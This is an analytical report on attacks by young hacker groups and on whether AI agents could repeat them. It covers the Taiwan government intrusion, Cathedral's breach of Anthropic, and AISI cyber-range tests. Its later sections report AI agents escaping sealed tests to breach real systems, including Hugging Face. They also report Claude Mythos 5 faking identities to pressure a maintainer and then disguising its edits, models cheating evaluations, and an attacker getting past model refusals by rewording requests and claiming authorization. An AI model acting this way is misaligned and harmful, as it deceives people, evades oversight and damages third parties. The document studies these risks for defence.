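The agents mostly got into the accounts by guessing passwords. Kevin Surace, the head of the security company TokenCore, explains in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* that one government interface showed employees' names, departments and usernames without requiring a login. The agents used this list to find accounts, then tried predictable passwords based on employees' identifiers. They used image recognition to solve the CAPTCHAs meant to keep automated programs out.

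Mirai had also succeeded by guessing passwords, but it drew on the same fixed list of factory passwords for every device. The agents in Taiwan first had to find the directory and then work out which guesses suited that organization. A conventional program could make the guesses just as quickly once somebody had told it the pattern. The agents may have added the ability to find the pattern and move on to the next system without waiting for a programmer.

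Amir Becker, an executive at Dream, said that when something blocked the agents, they researched other techniques and adapted. The firewall attacker had failed to do this a few months earlier. Taipei Times (2026) reports 12 waves of attacks in the four days, which is consistent with a system that kept trying. But Becker's company sells security products, and the number of waves does not show how many overcame a real obstacle.

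Sources disagree about how independent the agents were. CNN reported that they decided what to do next without human intervention, and Kenny Huang, chairman of the Taiwan Network Information Center, believed this was the first publicly known fully automated attack on a government. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs instead described a "hybrid approach" that combined AI agents with conventional hacking. Surace called the attack "near-autonomous" because people had chosen the targets, set the goals, assembled the system and reportedly persuaded the underlying model that this was an authorized test. These descriptions are largely compatible if people set up the campaign and then left most of the steps to the agents.

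Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd thought an agent could keep working without running out of ideas, but could not know which of the 21 systems mattered most to their owner. He may have overstated the second point, since Claude had sorted stolen data by its likely value to spies in the espionage campaign. But Claude had also mistaken public information for important discoveries, so Ford was right that this kind of judgement was a weakness.

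The attackers' skill is unknown. Internal material in simplified Chinese led experts to suspect a link to mainland China, but neither Taiwan nor Dream confirmed where the attack came from. The attackers got in by guessing passwords, which did not require a government's resources. Someone also had to turn the public agents into a working system, which may have been harder.

It is also unclear how well the defenders responded. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports the ministry's statement that the affected bodies had "handled" the attack. That could mean they removed the intruders, but by Dream's count the agents had already taken thousands of records.

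### Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026

In October 2026, Cathedral, an American startup that makes AI security tools, used agents to get into some of Anthropic's business systems through software made by other companies. The agents took less than 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers who find and report security flaws.

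The two companies describe the result differently. Cathedral claimed that the agents had found ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), which draws on *The Washington Post*. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems. It said they had seen business contact details and basic records of some user accounts, but not the company's source code, its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) or users' conversations with Claude.

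Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software. The 12-hour figure does not include that time. If those attempts lasted three full days, the whole operation took 84 hours, seven times as long.

The change of target mattered as much as the speed. After failing to break into Anthropic directly, Cathedral tried the company's suppliers. Lapsus$ had similarly reached Okta through the outsourcing company Sitel, and the Salesloft Drift thieves had used one supplier's tokens to reach many companies. It is not clear whether Cathedral's agents turned to suppliers on their own or because the researchers directed them to.

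Cathedral's agents exploited weaknesses in the software, so Cathedral did not need a stolen password or a bribed employee as Lapsus$ did. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report on the same *Washington Post* article, says that Anthropic switched off the affected products until their makers had confirmed a fix. The weaknesses may therefore have been zero-days, though they could also have been errors in how the products connected to Anthropic's systems.

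Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the same route. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything its researchers had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, as good practice in security research requires.

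Both sides had something at stake. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack, and one of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had a reputation to protect. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the newspaper and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He thought that every company has difficulty managing the risk from outside software, but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

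Cathedral's researchers were not amateurs either. Investors had valued the company at $1.4 billion, and its agents were its main business. Yildirim, citing Reuters, also mentions a campaign that may be closer to the young groups' circumstances. Over several weeks, a Chinese-speaking hacker reportedly used agents running on DeepSeek and Claude Code to attack over 1,200 business websites and got into more than 100 of them. It is unclear how skilled the hacker was or how much data the agents took.

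### Tests on simulated company networks

In real intrusions, an agent's ability is hard to separate from its operators' skill. Controlled tests can separate them better because every model faces the same network and nobody helps. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests on "cyber ranges", practice networks built for simulated attacks. An agent has to plan and carry out a long series of steps, with later steps depending on earlier ones.

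One range, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In the spring of 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version that AISI tested in May succeeded in 6 of 10. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

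Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. For 6 successes in 10, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 26 to 88 per cent, and the rise from three successes to six could be partly luck. The evidence is stronger that these models can sometimes finish the attack without help. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also tested by AISI that spring, was the second model to complete one of the simulations from start to finish.

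A long attack requires high reliability at each step. If all 32 steps were independent and equally difficult, a model that completes the attack 60 per cent of the time would have about a 98.4 per cent chance of success at each step, and one that completes it 30 per cent of the time would have about a 96.3 per cent chance. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the chance of completing the attack.

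The ranges were easier targets than a real company. They were small and undefended, so nobody noticed the intruder, cut off an account or disconnected the network, as Transport for London had done. The agents also started with access, so they did not have to get past a help desk, buy a working password or deceive an employee.

The tests therefore cover the later stages of an intrusion, where the attacker has to find useful credentials, gain wider access rights and reach valuable systems. The firewall attacker got stuck at these stages, and Jubair and Flowers needed technical knowledge for them as well as a persuasive call. The results suggest that by May 2026 the best models could supply much of that knowledge on a weakly protected network. The tests don't show how the same models would do against a team trying to remove them.

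AISI has found cheating in all its evaluations of models' hacking ability. A model that takes an unintended shortcut may get credit for an attack it did not carry out, unless the evaluators notice. An agent may also learn more about a test than the test's designers expect. When AISI ran OpenClaw in a closed test environment in April 2026, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

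AI models have also breached live systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed such breaches, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation (Salivio, 2026, *AI models breach live systems in cybersecurity tests*).

Mythos Preview's results will soon be out of date as a measure of what is possible. AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. METR, a research non-profit, found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 for the related skill of programming. At that rate, the length increases about sevenfold in a year. The trend may not continue unchanged, and the latest models were already well above it.

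Attackers can't always use the most capable models, because the companies that make them may restrict access or ban attackers' accounts. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid both problems. AISI reported in the summer of 2026 that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap holds for Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, a downloadable model of similar ability would arrive between August and November 2026. Running a very large model takes expensive hardware, though an attacker could rent it.

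### How results change with a larger budget

The young groups succeeded partly because they kept trying. An agent's closest equivalent to this persistence is its computing budget, which testers usually measure in tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). A larger budget lets the agent investigate an error for longer, try another method or go back to an earlier step.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the AI security company Irregular, found that agents succeeded more often with larger token budgets. An agent that fails an evaluation with a small budget may therefore have the ability but run out of tokens. A later AISI study found that raising the limit also changed how difficult a task agents could solve and how quickly the leading models appeared to be improving. AISI tracked the models' progress on The Last Ones with budgets of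 up to 100 million tokens.

A simple calculation shows why extra attempts can matter so much in a long attack. Let *q* be the chance that one attempt at a step succeeds, and let the agent make up to *k* attempts at each step. The chance of getting past one step is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ, the same formula as for repeated phone calls. To complete all 32 steps, the agent has to get past every one of them, so its chance is

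[1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ]³².

The table uses *q* = 50 per cent. This is an invented figure, not one of AISI's measurements.

| Attempts allowed at each step | Chance of getting past one step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | about 1 in 4 billion |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 36% |
| 6 | 98.4% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 97% |

An agent that fails each step of a 32-step attack half the time has practically no chance of finishing if it can try each step only once. If it can try each step up to six times, it finishes more often than not. Each step takes about two attempts on average, so the whole attack takes about 64.

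This makes persistence more valuable to an agent inside a network than to a caller outside it, who needs only one of many attempts to succeed. The agent must complete 32 steps in a row, and without retries a single mistake would end the attack.

The calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences and that the next one is just as likely to work. That may be nearly true on an undefended practice network, but on a real one each failure can alert somebody. If every attempt carried a 1 per cent chance of detection, an agent making 64 attempts would have a 47 per cent chance of being detected before it finished. An agent that tried everything as fast as possible would give defenders more to notice than a careful one, which might make fewer mistakes.

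Retrying an exploit also does not help when the victim has already fixed the flaw, as the firewall attacker found. More computing power is therefore most useful when several routes exist and the agent has not yet found the right one. Cathedral's path into Anthropic is an example, since days of direct attempts failed but a different route worked within hours.

An attacker can also start over after a failed run. If each complete run has a 60 per cent chance of success and the runs are independent, at least one of three will succeed about 94 per cent of the time. If an agent solves a practice network in 3 of 10 attempts, seven runs would give it a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. But a practice network resets after each run, whereas a company that has caught one intruder will probably have changed its passwords before the next attempt.

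### Phishing messages and automated calls

AISI's agents began inside the network, so its tests did not cover the messages and phone calls that the young groups usually used to get in. Other researchers have tested that stage on people.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested four kinds of phishing email on a total of 101 participants. In the fully automated version, AI collected public information about each person and wrote a personalised email. Of the people who received one, 54 per cent clicked the link, the same proportion as for emails written by human experts. The click rate was 56 per cent when a person helped the AI, and 12 per cent for generic phishing emails.

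The groups were small, with about 25 people in each if they were split evenly, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the AI and the experts. The gap between personal and ordinary emails is too large to be due to the small groups. In practice, automation saves effort on personal messages, since an expert has to research every recipient separately.

The 54 per cent also counts only clicks. After clicking, the recipient still has to enter a password, and the attacker has to get past MFA. The figure is therefore not comparable with the roughly 4 per cent of Cloudflare employees who entered their passwords after the phishing texts of 2022. Hardware keys would stop a fake login page whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

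There is less evidence about phone calls. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-Automated Vishing Attacks*, built an automated caller from publicly available AI tools and tested it in a controlled experiment with 240 participants. Many of them revealed sensitive information to it, including some whom the researchers had warned about voice phishing. Participants generally found the conversations realistic. Both experiments used models from 2024, so they probably underestimate what current systems can do.

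Neither experiment tested a trained help desk, the target of Scattered Spider's best-known calls. A strict rule like Iqor's would stop an automated caller, just as Iqor's stopped Lapsus$. At a company with weaker checks, the caller would only need to find the right personal details and sound believable.

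## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The young groups often got in by similar means, but the cases differ in how much work remained once they were inside. The table compares the main attacks with two from 2025 and 2026 in which the attackers used AI. It leaves out the espionage campaign of September 2025 because Anthropic attributed it to state-backed professionals, and the attack on Taiwan's government because the attackers' skill is unknown.

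| Case | Way in | Hardest technical step | Known attempts | Bought or borrowed | Harm | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai, 2016 | Factory passwords | Writing malware that spread by itself | Ten guesses per visit to a device | Nothing essential; others later reused the code | Well-known sites offline for hours or days | Its authors withdrew after FBI questioning; copies continued |
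| Twitter, 2020 | Calls to employees | Using passwords and MFA approvals in time | Unknown; four employees gave up credentials | Nothing known | 130 accounts targeted, about $118,000 taken | Arrests |
| Twilio and others, 2022 | Texts linking to fake login pages | Using login codes before they expired | Unknown; 9,931 sets of credentials collected | Possibly phone numbers taken from phone companies | Data of 209 Twilio customers, among others | Twilio cut off access; prosecutions followed |
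| Cloudflare, 2022 | None; similar texts failed | Getting past hardware keys | At least 76 employees, three passwords | Nothing known | No intrusion | Hardware keys |
| Lapsus$, 2021 to 2022 | Bought logins, bribes, SIM swaps, repeated prompts | Exploiting Active Directory | Unknown; days of refused requests at Iqor | Logins, SIM swaps, insiders, free tools | Nearly $10 million in company costs; deleted government data | Probably arrests |
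| MGM Resorts, 2023 | Call to the help desk, by one hacker's account | Locking over 100 host machines | Unknown | ALPHV's ransomware | About $100 million in lost earnings | Unknown |
| Snowflake customers, 2024 | Old stolen passwords | Writing tools to explore the accounts | Unknown; about 165 organizations warned of possible exposure | Infostealer logins | AT&T call records; over $2.5 million in ransoms | Arrests; Snowflake later made MFA compulsory |
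| Transport for London, 2024 | Partial logins and a call to the help desk | Gaining full administrator access | Several failed reset requests | Partial logins | About £29 million; data on almost 10 million people | Disconnection, then arrests |
| M&S and Co-op, 2025 | Impersonation involving a third party, at M&S | Locking M&S's systems | Unknown | Possibly DragonForce's ransomware | Estimated profit losses of £300 million and £80 million | Co-op's shutdown limited its damage |
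| Salesforce customers, 2025 | Calls persuading employees to approve an app | Automating the downloads | Unknown | Possibly a partner for extortion | Data allegedly stolen from dozens of companies | Some victims cut off the thefts |
| Extortion with Claude Code, 2025 | VPN access points and stolen credentials | Rewriting tools to escape detection | Thousands of access points scanned | An AI coding agent | At least 17 organizations targeted | Anthropic banned the accounts |
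| FortiGate firewalls, 2026 | Guessed administrator passwords | Taking over Active Directory | Unknown; over 600 devices opened | AI services for tools and plans | Stolen credentials; no reported ransomware | Unknown |

Most figures for attempts are missing because victims and investigators rarely count failures. They have more reason to find out how an intruder got in than to reconstruct every failed call.

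The attackers may have succeeded because they kept trying until something worked, bought the parts of the attack they could not do themselves, had more skill than their reputation suggests, or faced weak defences. All four can be true of one attack. At Transport for London, the two hackers started with bought credentials, kept asking the help desk until it agreed to a reset, and then needed technical knowledge to take over the network.

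### Persistence

Persistence helps most when attackers lose little by failing and the next attempt can turn out differently. Mirai's devices could keep guessing passwords, and Lapsus$ could replace each T-Mobile account the company blocked. Uber's contractor refused a login request before accepting a later one.

It explains the Snowflake thefts less well. Retrying a password that its owner has changed never works, so the thieves gained by testing many different logins. The MGM attack may have needed only one call, if the teenager who described it was telling the truth.

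Persistent attackers also failed at times. Lapsus$ spent days on Iqor's support staff without success, and the firewall attacker could not get a standard exploit to work on updated servers.

### The criminal market

Criminal suppliers helped most when the young hackers lacked something that takes time or expertise to build. The callers who attacked MGM got their ransomware from ALPHV, and other people's malware had already collected the Snowflake passwords. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that low-skill attackers could get started for a few thousand dollars and still succeed against well-defended organizations. It cites the security company Recorded Future, which saw infostealers increase the number of credentials on sale by 600 per cent during 2022. Some attackers paid access brokers with cryptocurrency they had stolen or extorted from earlier victims.

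Ransomware groups also increasingly rely on access that other intruders have gained. Kutscher reports that in 2025 they started from such access in 30 per cent of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated, double the 2024 share.

The market does not explain Mirai, whose creators were sellers, or the Twitter breach, where the callers got what they needed by talking to employees. A purchase also does not guarantee access. Lapsus$ already had passwords for Iqor accounts but could not get past the MFA.

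### Skill and the word "amateur"

Technical skill seems to have mattered more once attackers were inside a network than it did for getting in. Jubair and Flowers gained full control at Transport for London, whereas the firewall attacker usually got stuck when a network differed from what he had planned for. Mirai is an exception because its creators needed programming skill to make a crude method of entry work on a large scale. The Twitter hackers needed much less of that skill because the company's own support tools could reset the accounts they wanted.

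People who call the attackers amateurs point to their simple methods and lack of zero-days. Joyce stressed that the techniques were already well known. The Board found that the attackers generally used other people's tools instead of writing their own.

But the same review describes people who could deceive employees in several languages and understood how their targets did business. Some of them used a certificate stolen from another victim to disguise malicious software and get it past security programs. The Board combined evidence about several groups, though, so we cannot assume that the teenagers in Lapsus$ could do all of this.

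That an attack used no zero-days is weak evidence that the attackers lacked skill, because even an expert has little reason to use one when a password can be bought for a few dollars. Impressive technique in one attack is equally weak evidence that the other attacks required such technique.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as skill. A caller who has practised on phone companies since age 14 may know little about software flaws and still be an expert at getting a password reset. Fluent English, which these hackers did not have to study, was one of their most useful assets. Counting only technical ability therefore makes the attacks look easier to copy than they were.

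The people describing the attackers often have something to gain as well. A company that was breached may prefer to describe its attackers as sophisticated, and critics of its security may prefer to emphasize how young they were.

### Weak defences

Weak defences explain all the attackers' successes in a loose sense, because every organization they entered had some weakness they could use. The explanation is strongest when an ordinary precaution would have stopped the attack. For example, a different random password on each camera would have defeated the original Mirai, and working MFA would have blocked most of the Snowflake logins.

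It fits Nvidia and Okta less well. Nvidia allowed only approved devices on its VPN, and Lapsus$ said it had enrolled one of its own. At Okta, MFA stopped the first login attempt, and the intruder then took over a contractor's computer that was already logged in.

Serious weaknesses are also too common to explain why one company suffered a famous breach and another did not. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that only 23 per cent of suppliers with missing or badly secured MFA on their cloud accounts had fully fixed the problem. Half of the problems with weak passwords and wrongly set permissions took almost eight months to fix.

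### The failures nobody counted

We know about most of these attacks because they succeeded or because police caught someone. Suppose a group is known to have breached 10 companies. If it tried 20, half of its attempts worked, but if it tried 10,000, only one in a thousand did. The list of breaches would be the same either way, so we can't work out the success rate from it.

Explanations are also harder to test because failed attacks are missing from the record. Persistence and weak defences can't explain why some attacks succeeded if the groups that failed were just as persistent and their targets were no better protected.

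Defences seem to have had a large influence on which organizations the attackers could get into. The best available evidence is that the same attackers succeeded against some targets and failed against others. The phishers of 2022 got into Twilio but not Cloudflare, Lapsus$ got into T-Mobile but not Iqor, and the firewall attacker took over poorly protected networks but not well-protected ones. Each attacker's skill was roughly constant across these targets, while the defences differed.

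These are only three comparisons, and none is perfect. The texts to Twilio's employees continued for weeks, whereas those to Cloudflare's employees arrived within a single minute. Cloudflare also had a commercial reason to publicize an attack it had stopped, and other companies that stopped attacks may not have reported them.

Many successful attacks go unreported too. The Board cites a survey in which only 34 per cent of respondents believed a supplier would tell them about a breach.

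Larger collections of cases reduce the bias towards famous victims. Verizon examined more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, using data from almost a hundred contributors covering October 2024 to November 2025. Mandiant's figures, published by Kutscher, come from its own 2025 investigations and include only cases where it could identify how the attackers got in.

| How the breach began | Verizon | Mandiant |
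|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing (email only, for Mandiant) | 16% | 6% |
| Deception through an invented story, often by phone | 6% | 11% (voice phishing) |
| Access gained by an earlier intruder | No separate figure | 10% |

If the categories do not overlap, stolen credentials and deception together started 35 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's data, slightly more than exploits did. Mandiant's corresponding total is 26 per cent, less than its figure for exploits. That total would be higher if some of the earlier intruders had also used stolen credentials or deception.

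Attackers use credentials both to start a breach and to go further once inside. According to Descope (2026), Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39 per cent of breaches, more than any other method. It was the starting point in 13 per cent, or 16 per cent by the previous year's way of counting. The hackers at Transport for London likewise used one employee's login to reach more powerful accounts.

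The methods these young groups use account for most cloud intrusions. SecurityWeek reports that voice phishing was the most common way in. Another 17 per cent of intrusions began with a break-in at another company, as the Salesloft Drift thefts did, 16 per cent with stolen credentials, 15 per cent with email phishing and 14 per cent with insiders.

These totals mix teenagers with professional criminals and spies, and they leave out failed attempts. Phishing tests come closer to measuring a success rate because the tester knows how many people received each message. In the tests Verizon collected, the median success rate was 40 per cent higher for calls, texts and similar methods than for email. However, an employee who clicks a link in a test may not have given away a password, and a test may be less convincing than a caller who has studied the company.

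### What held against the attackers

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, organizations were especially resilient if they used MFA based on an app or a physical token, or if they quickly detected unusual account activity. Those that had response plans and followed them suffered less damage.

App-based MFA is not always enough, since Uber's contractor let an attacker in by approving a prompt. In its more detailed findings, the Board said that asking the user to match a number was an improvement and that hardware keys held up best. One organization abolished approval prompts. Another began checking employees by video before resetting their MFA, which helps against attackers who call the help desk, a tactic that hardware keys do not stop.

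Fast detection limits what an intruder can do with a working login. Rehearsing the response helps because the response can itself be disruptive. Some victims did not know which systems they could safely switch off and had to draw up an inventory during the attack. Lapsus$ also joined the channels where its victims discussed their response. Companies that had set up a separate channel could plan without the intruders listening.

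The Board found that expensive security software on employees' computers did not effectively protect against social engineering, and that advanced products could not replace basic measures. Training had some effect, and one company with almost 100,000 employees and contractors reported a dramatic improvement in spotting simulated phishing.

The Board relied on organizations that chose to take part, and it did not run an experiment. A company with hardware keys probably also has more security staff and better records, so the keys may not be the only reason it resisted attacks. Cloudflare's login records are stronger evidence that the keys themselves helped.

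### Arrests, penalties and diversion

Organizations ended individual intrusions by detecting the hackers and disconnecting them, but the hackers could start again elsewhere. Arrest did not always prevent this, since Kurtaj and Flowers both carried out major attacks while on bail. Flowers's next arrest did interrupt his attacks on two American hospital groups.

The Board concluded that arrests discourage cybercriminals, but that lighter penalties for juveniles may not deter them from offending again. It also warned that criminal gangs exploit young people's legal status, and that the young people then face consequences that could otherwise fall on the adults behind them. Its evidence on deterrence is mostly researchers' opinions and the example of Lapsus$, which announced its return days after the arrests of March 2022. The Board recognized that lighter sentences for minors reflect how responsible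 a society considers them to be.

Young offenders in general reoffend more often than adults, so repeat offending by teenagers does not prove that light penalties cause it. In the British figures cited in the National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026), 32.9 per cent of juvenile offenders and 25.8 per cent of adults committed another proven offence within a year. A longer sentence may also do little to deter someone who does not expect to be caught.

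Diversion programmes try to direct young hackers towards legal uses of their skills. In 2023 the Board noted that Britain and the Netherlands had such programmes but the United States did not, and recommended that Congress consider funding them. Flowers had declined the British programme less than a year before he attacked Transport for London.

The National Crime Agency has since followed 1,041 people referred to the British programme between December 2017 and April 2025. By September 2025, six of them (0.58 per cent) had a proven new offence under the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's main hacking law. The agency compares this with the 1.14 per cent rate of persistent hacking among teenagers in a general survey. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the programme runs from 0.3 to 1.3 per cent, so the difference could be due to chance. The survey also asked teenagers what they had done,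 while the agency counted only offences in police records, and much hacking never leads to a charge.

The result for crime of all kinds looks stronger. Of those referred, 13.8 per cent committed another proven offence, compared with a benchmark of 29.35 per cent. That benchmark is a simple average of the national rates for juveniles and adults. Weighting it by the 842 juveniles and 199 adults in the programme would raise it to about 31.5 per cent and widen the gap.

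However, the two groups differ. The national rates cover people who have already received a caution or conviction, while the programme included a few children under ten, who are too young to be prosecuted in England and Wales. People without a criminal record are less likely to offend. The agency had no comparison group and makes no causal claim, although it suggests the programme was probably more successful than its figures indicate.

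Young people who hack for money may also be more likely to reoffend. Of 15 participants with a previous offence of fraud by false representation, six (40 per cent) committed another offence of some kind, compared with 13.4 per cent of the rest. The sample is small, but the agency suggests that offenders who want money may need a different programme from those who are mainly curious.

The Dutch programme, Hack_Right, places young first offenders with organizations that teach them about ethical hacking. After 14 pilots, researchers at The Hague University of Applied Sciences interviewed 28 people involved. They studied the programme's design and delivery, not whether participants reoffended, and found it was still under development. According to the abstract of *An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers*, a study of the same programme, there was not yet an effective way to prevent these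 offenders from reoffending.

Better evidence would be hard to get because proven hacking offences are rare. If a programme halved the rate from 1.14 to 0.57 per cent, a trial would need about 4,100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The British programme received about 1,000 referrals in more than seven years.

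## Whether the record carries over to AI agents

People who were not technical experts broke into well-defended organizations, and they relied heavily on persistence, numbers and deception in place of expertise. AI agents that also fall short of expert level may be able to persist, work in large numbers and deceive people at low cost. If so, a rule that restricts AI only once it matches an expert's skill would not prevent this kind of attack.

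The record supports the first claim, but criminal suppliers and weak defences also helped, and many of the young hackers were more skilled than the word "amateur" suggests. The claim about agents depends on whether software can replace what these hackers brought to their attacks.

### Who makes the argument

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing whether the record carries over to AI agents. It argues that "AI agents do not need to be expert hackers to be effective attackers", because attackers will accept many failures if each attempt is cheap enough.

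An attempted break-in is profitable on average if its chance of success multiplied by the gain from success exceeds its cost. Suppose a successful break-in earns $50,000. A person who spends $500 worth of time on each attempt breaks even if one in 100 succeeds, while an agent that makes each attempt for $5 breaks even at one in 10,000.

Zhuo and colleagues assume a technically skilled attacker who is short of labour and wants the largest total profit from many victims. Their argument explains how mediocre agents could endanger thousands of neglected systems, but it gives less support to the idea that an unskilled person with a mediocre agent could breach a company like Microsoft.

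Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and the security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, October 2025) that an agent has to excel in only one of speed, scale, scope and sophistication to be useful. They expected AI to give "average criminals an outsized advantage".

Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) distinguishes the ability to do something from the skill of knowing how it works. "Script kiddies", who ran attack tools that other people had written, had ability without skill long before AI. Doctors and engineers learn ethical rules during their years of training, and Schneier worries that people with ability but no skill belong to no profession that would teach them such rules. That explanation fits the young hackers poorly, because many of them had practised for years, though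 in chat groups that rewarded crime.

A case from the security firm OALABS Research is better evidence that an agent can supply missing skill. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes how one attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to get into at least 14 companies. His instructions were often vague, but the agent researched the exposed systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploit code and collected the data. This is another case that investigators could study because the attacker was careless; he even edited his CV on the server he launched the attacks from.

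### Deception without a human caller

Much of the young groups' skill was social, and an agent that writes correct code might still fail to sound like a colleague. According to Communications of the ACM, experts stress that attacks also require precision, awareness of context and access to resources, which AI does not automatically give a novice.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive real people during an AISI test. The agent was working on a hacking challenge with open internet access and the usual misuse filters switched off. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

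Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused, but one refusal is little evidence of how often such an approach would work. AISI thought several of the agents' attempts had failed only narrowly, because people were vigilant.

Imitating a particular person's voice has also become easier. Google Cloud reports that attackers have copied executives' voices from recorded speeches and interviews and used the copies in calls to help desks. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes research systems that can hold the conversation as well. One of them, ScamAgent, keeps track of what the other person has said and divides a harmful goal into smaller parts to get past a model's restrictions.

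An agent with no social skills could still have used several of the methods in this record. Mirai got into cameras with factory passwords, and the Snowflake thieves used old logins.

### Giving up, or repeating the same mistake

A stubborn teenager may try something else after failing, whereas an agent might stop early or keep repeating the same steps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, earlier models gave up when they met an obstacle in its closed test environment. Newer models met the same obstacle, but got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, taking about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. They also exploited a zero-day.

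Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a smaller example of the same change. Because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, an exercise that was supposed to be sealed off had a working internet connection. Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious software package. It needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It found no free number, and its several attempts to get money for one failed. It then went back to looking for an email provider and found one that did not block it.

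When its first method failed, the agent tried another. This is closer to how Lapsus$ replaced each blocked T-Mobile account than to how the firewall attacker moved on to easier victims.

Running more copies of an agent helps less than it might seem if they all have the same blind spots. Suppose a model can get past 40 per cent of a certain kind of obstacle, with a 20 per cent chance on each run, and can never get past the rest. The chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds against a given obstacle is

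0.4 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ).

The chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds is 36 per cent, and more runs cannot raise it above 40 per cent. The average chance per run is 8 per cent. If every run had that same independent chance against every obstacle, at least one of ten runs would succeed 57 per cent of the time, and at least one of a hundred would almost always succeed.

The members of Lapsus$ had different contacts and ideas, so they may have been less likely to all get stuck at the same point. An operator can get some of that variety by using several models. Agents can also pass on what they learn. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

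### How much the victims noticed

Mass attempts create activity that defenders can notice, and this exposed some of these agents. AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Hugging Face also detected its intruders, with substantial help from its AI-based defences.

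During Anthropic's tests, Claude models got into the systems of three real organizations by exploiting weak passwords and using other basic techniques. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the break-ins. In one incident, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before it found a company it could enter.

Anthropic was also slow to notice. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and the company found them in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Noise is therefore a handicap against an organization that monitors its systems well, but an attacker who will accept any victim can look for one without good monitoring.

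### Closed accounts, open models and errands

An AI company can close an attacker's account, as Google Cloud says Google does to people who misuse its Gemini models, but the attacker can get a lot of help first. In the OALABS case, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine in more than 1,000 sessions. The attacker reworded the flagged requests, insisted he had permission to test the systems, and got the help he wanted. Uren points out that legitimate security testing and criminal hacking can look identical to anyone who doesn't know the user's intentions.

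Someone turned away by every company can still download an open-weight model, as a commentary in SC Media notes. Zhuo and colleagues warn that a small amount of retraining can remove a model's safety training.

In June 2026 Uren thought the OALABS attacker could have automated just as much with Qwen 3.6, a model people can run on their own machines. But he did not think criminals could simply ask an open-weight model to run an entire campaign. He described such models mainly as a way for experts to work faster.

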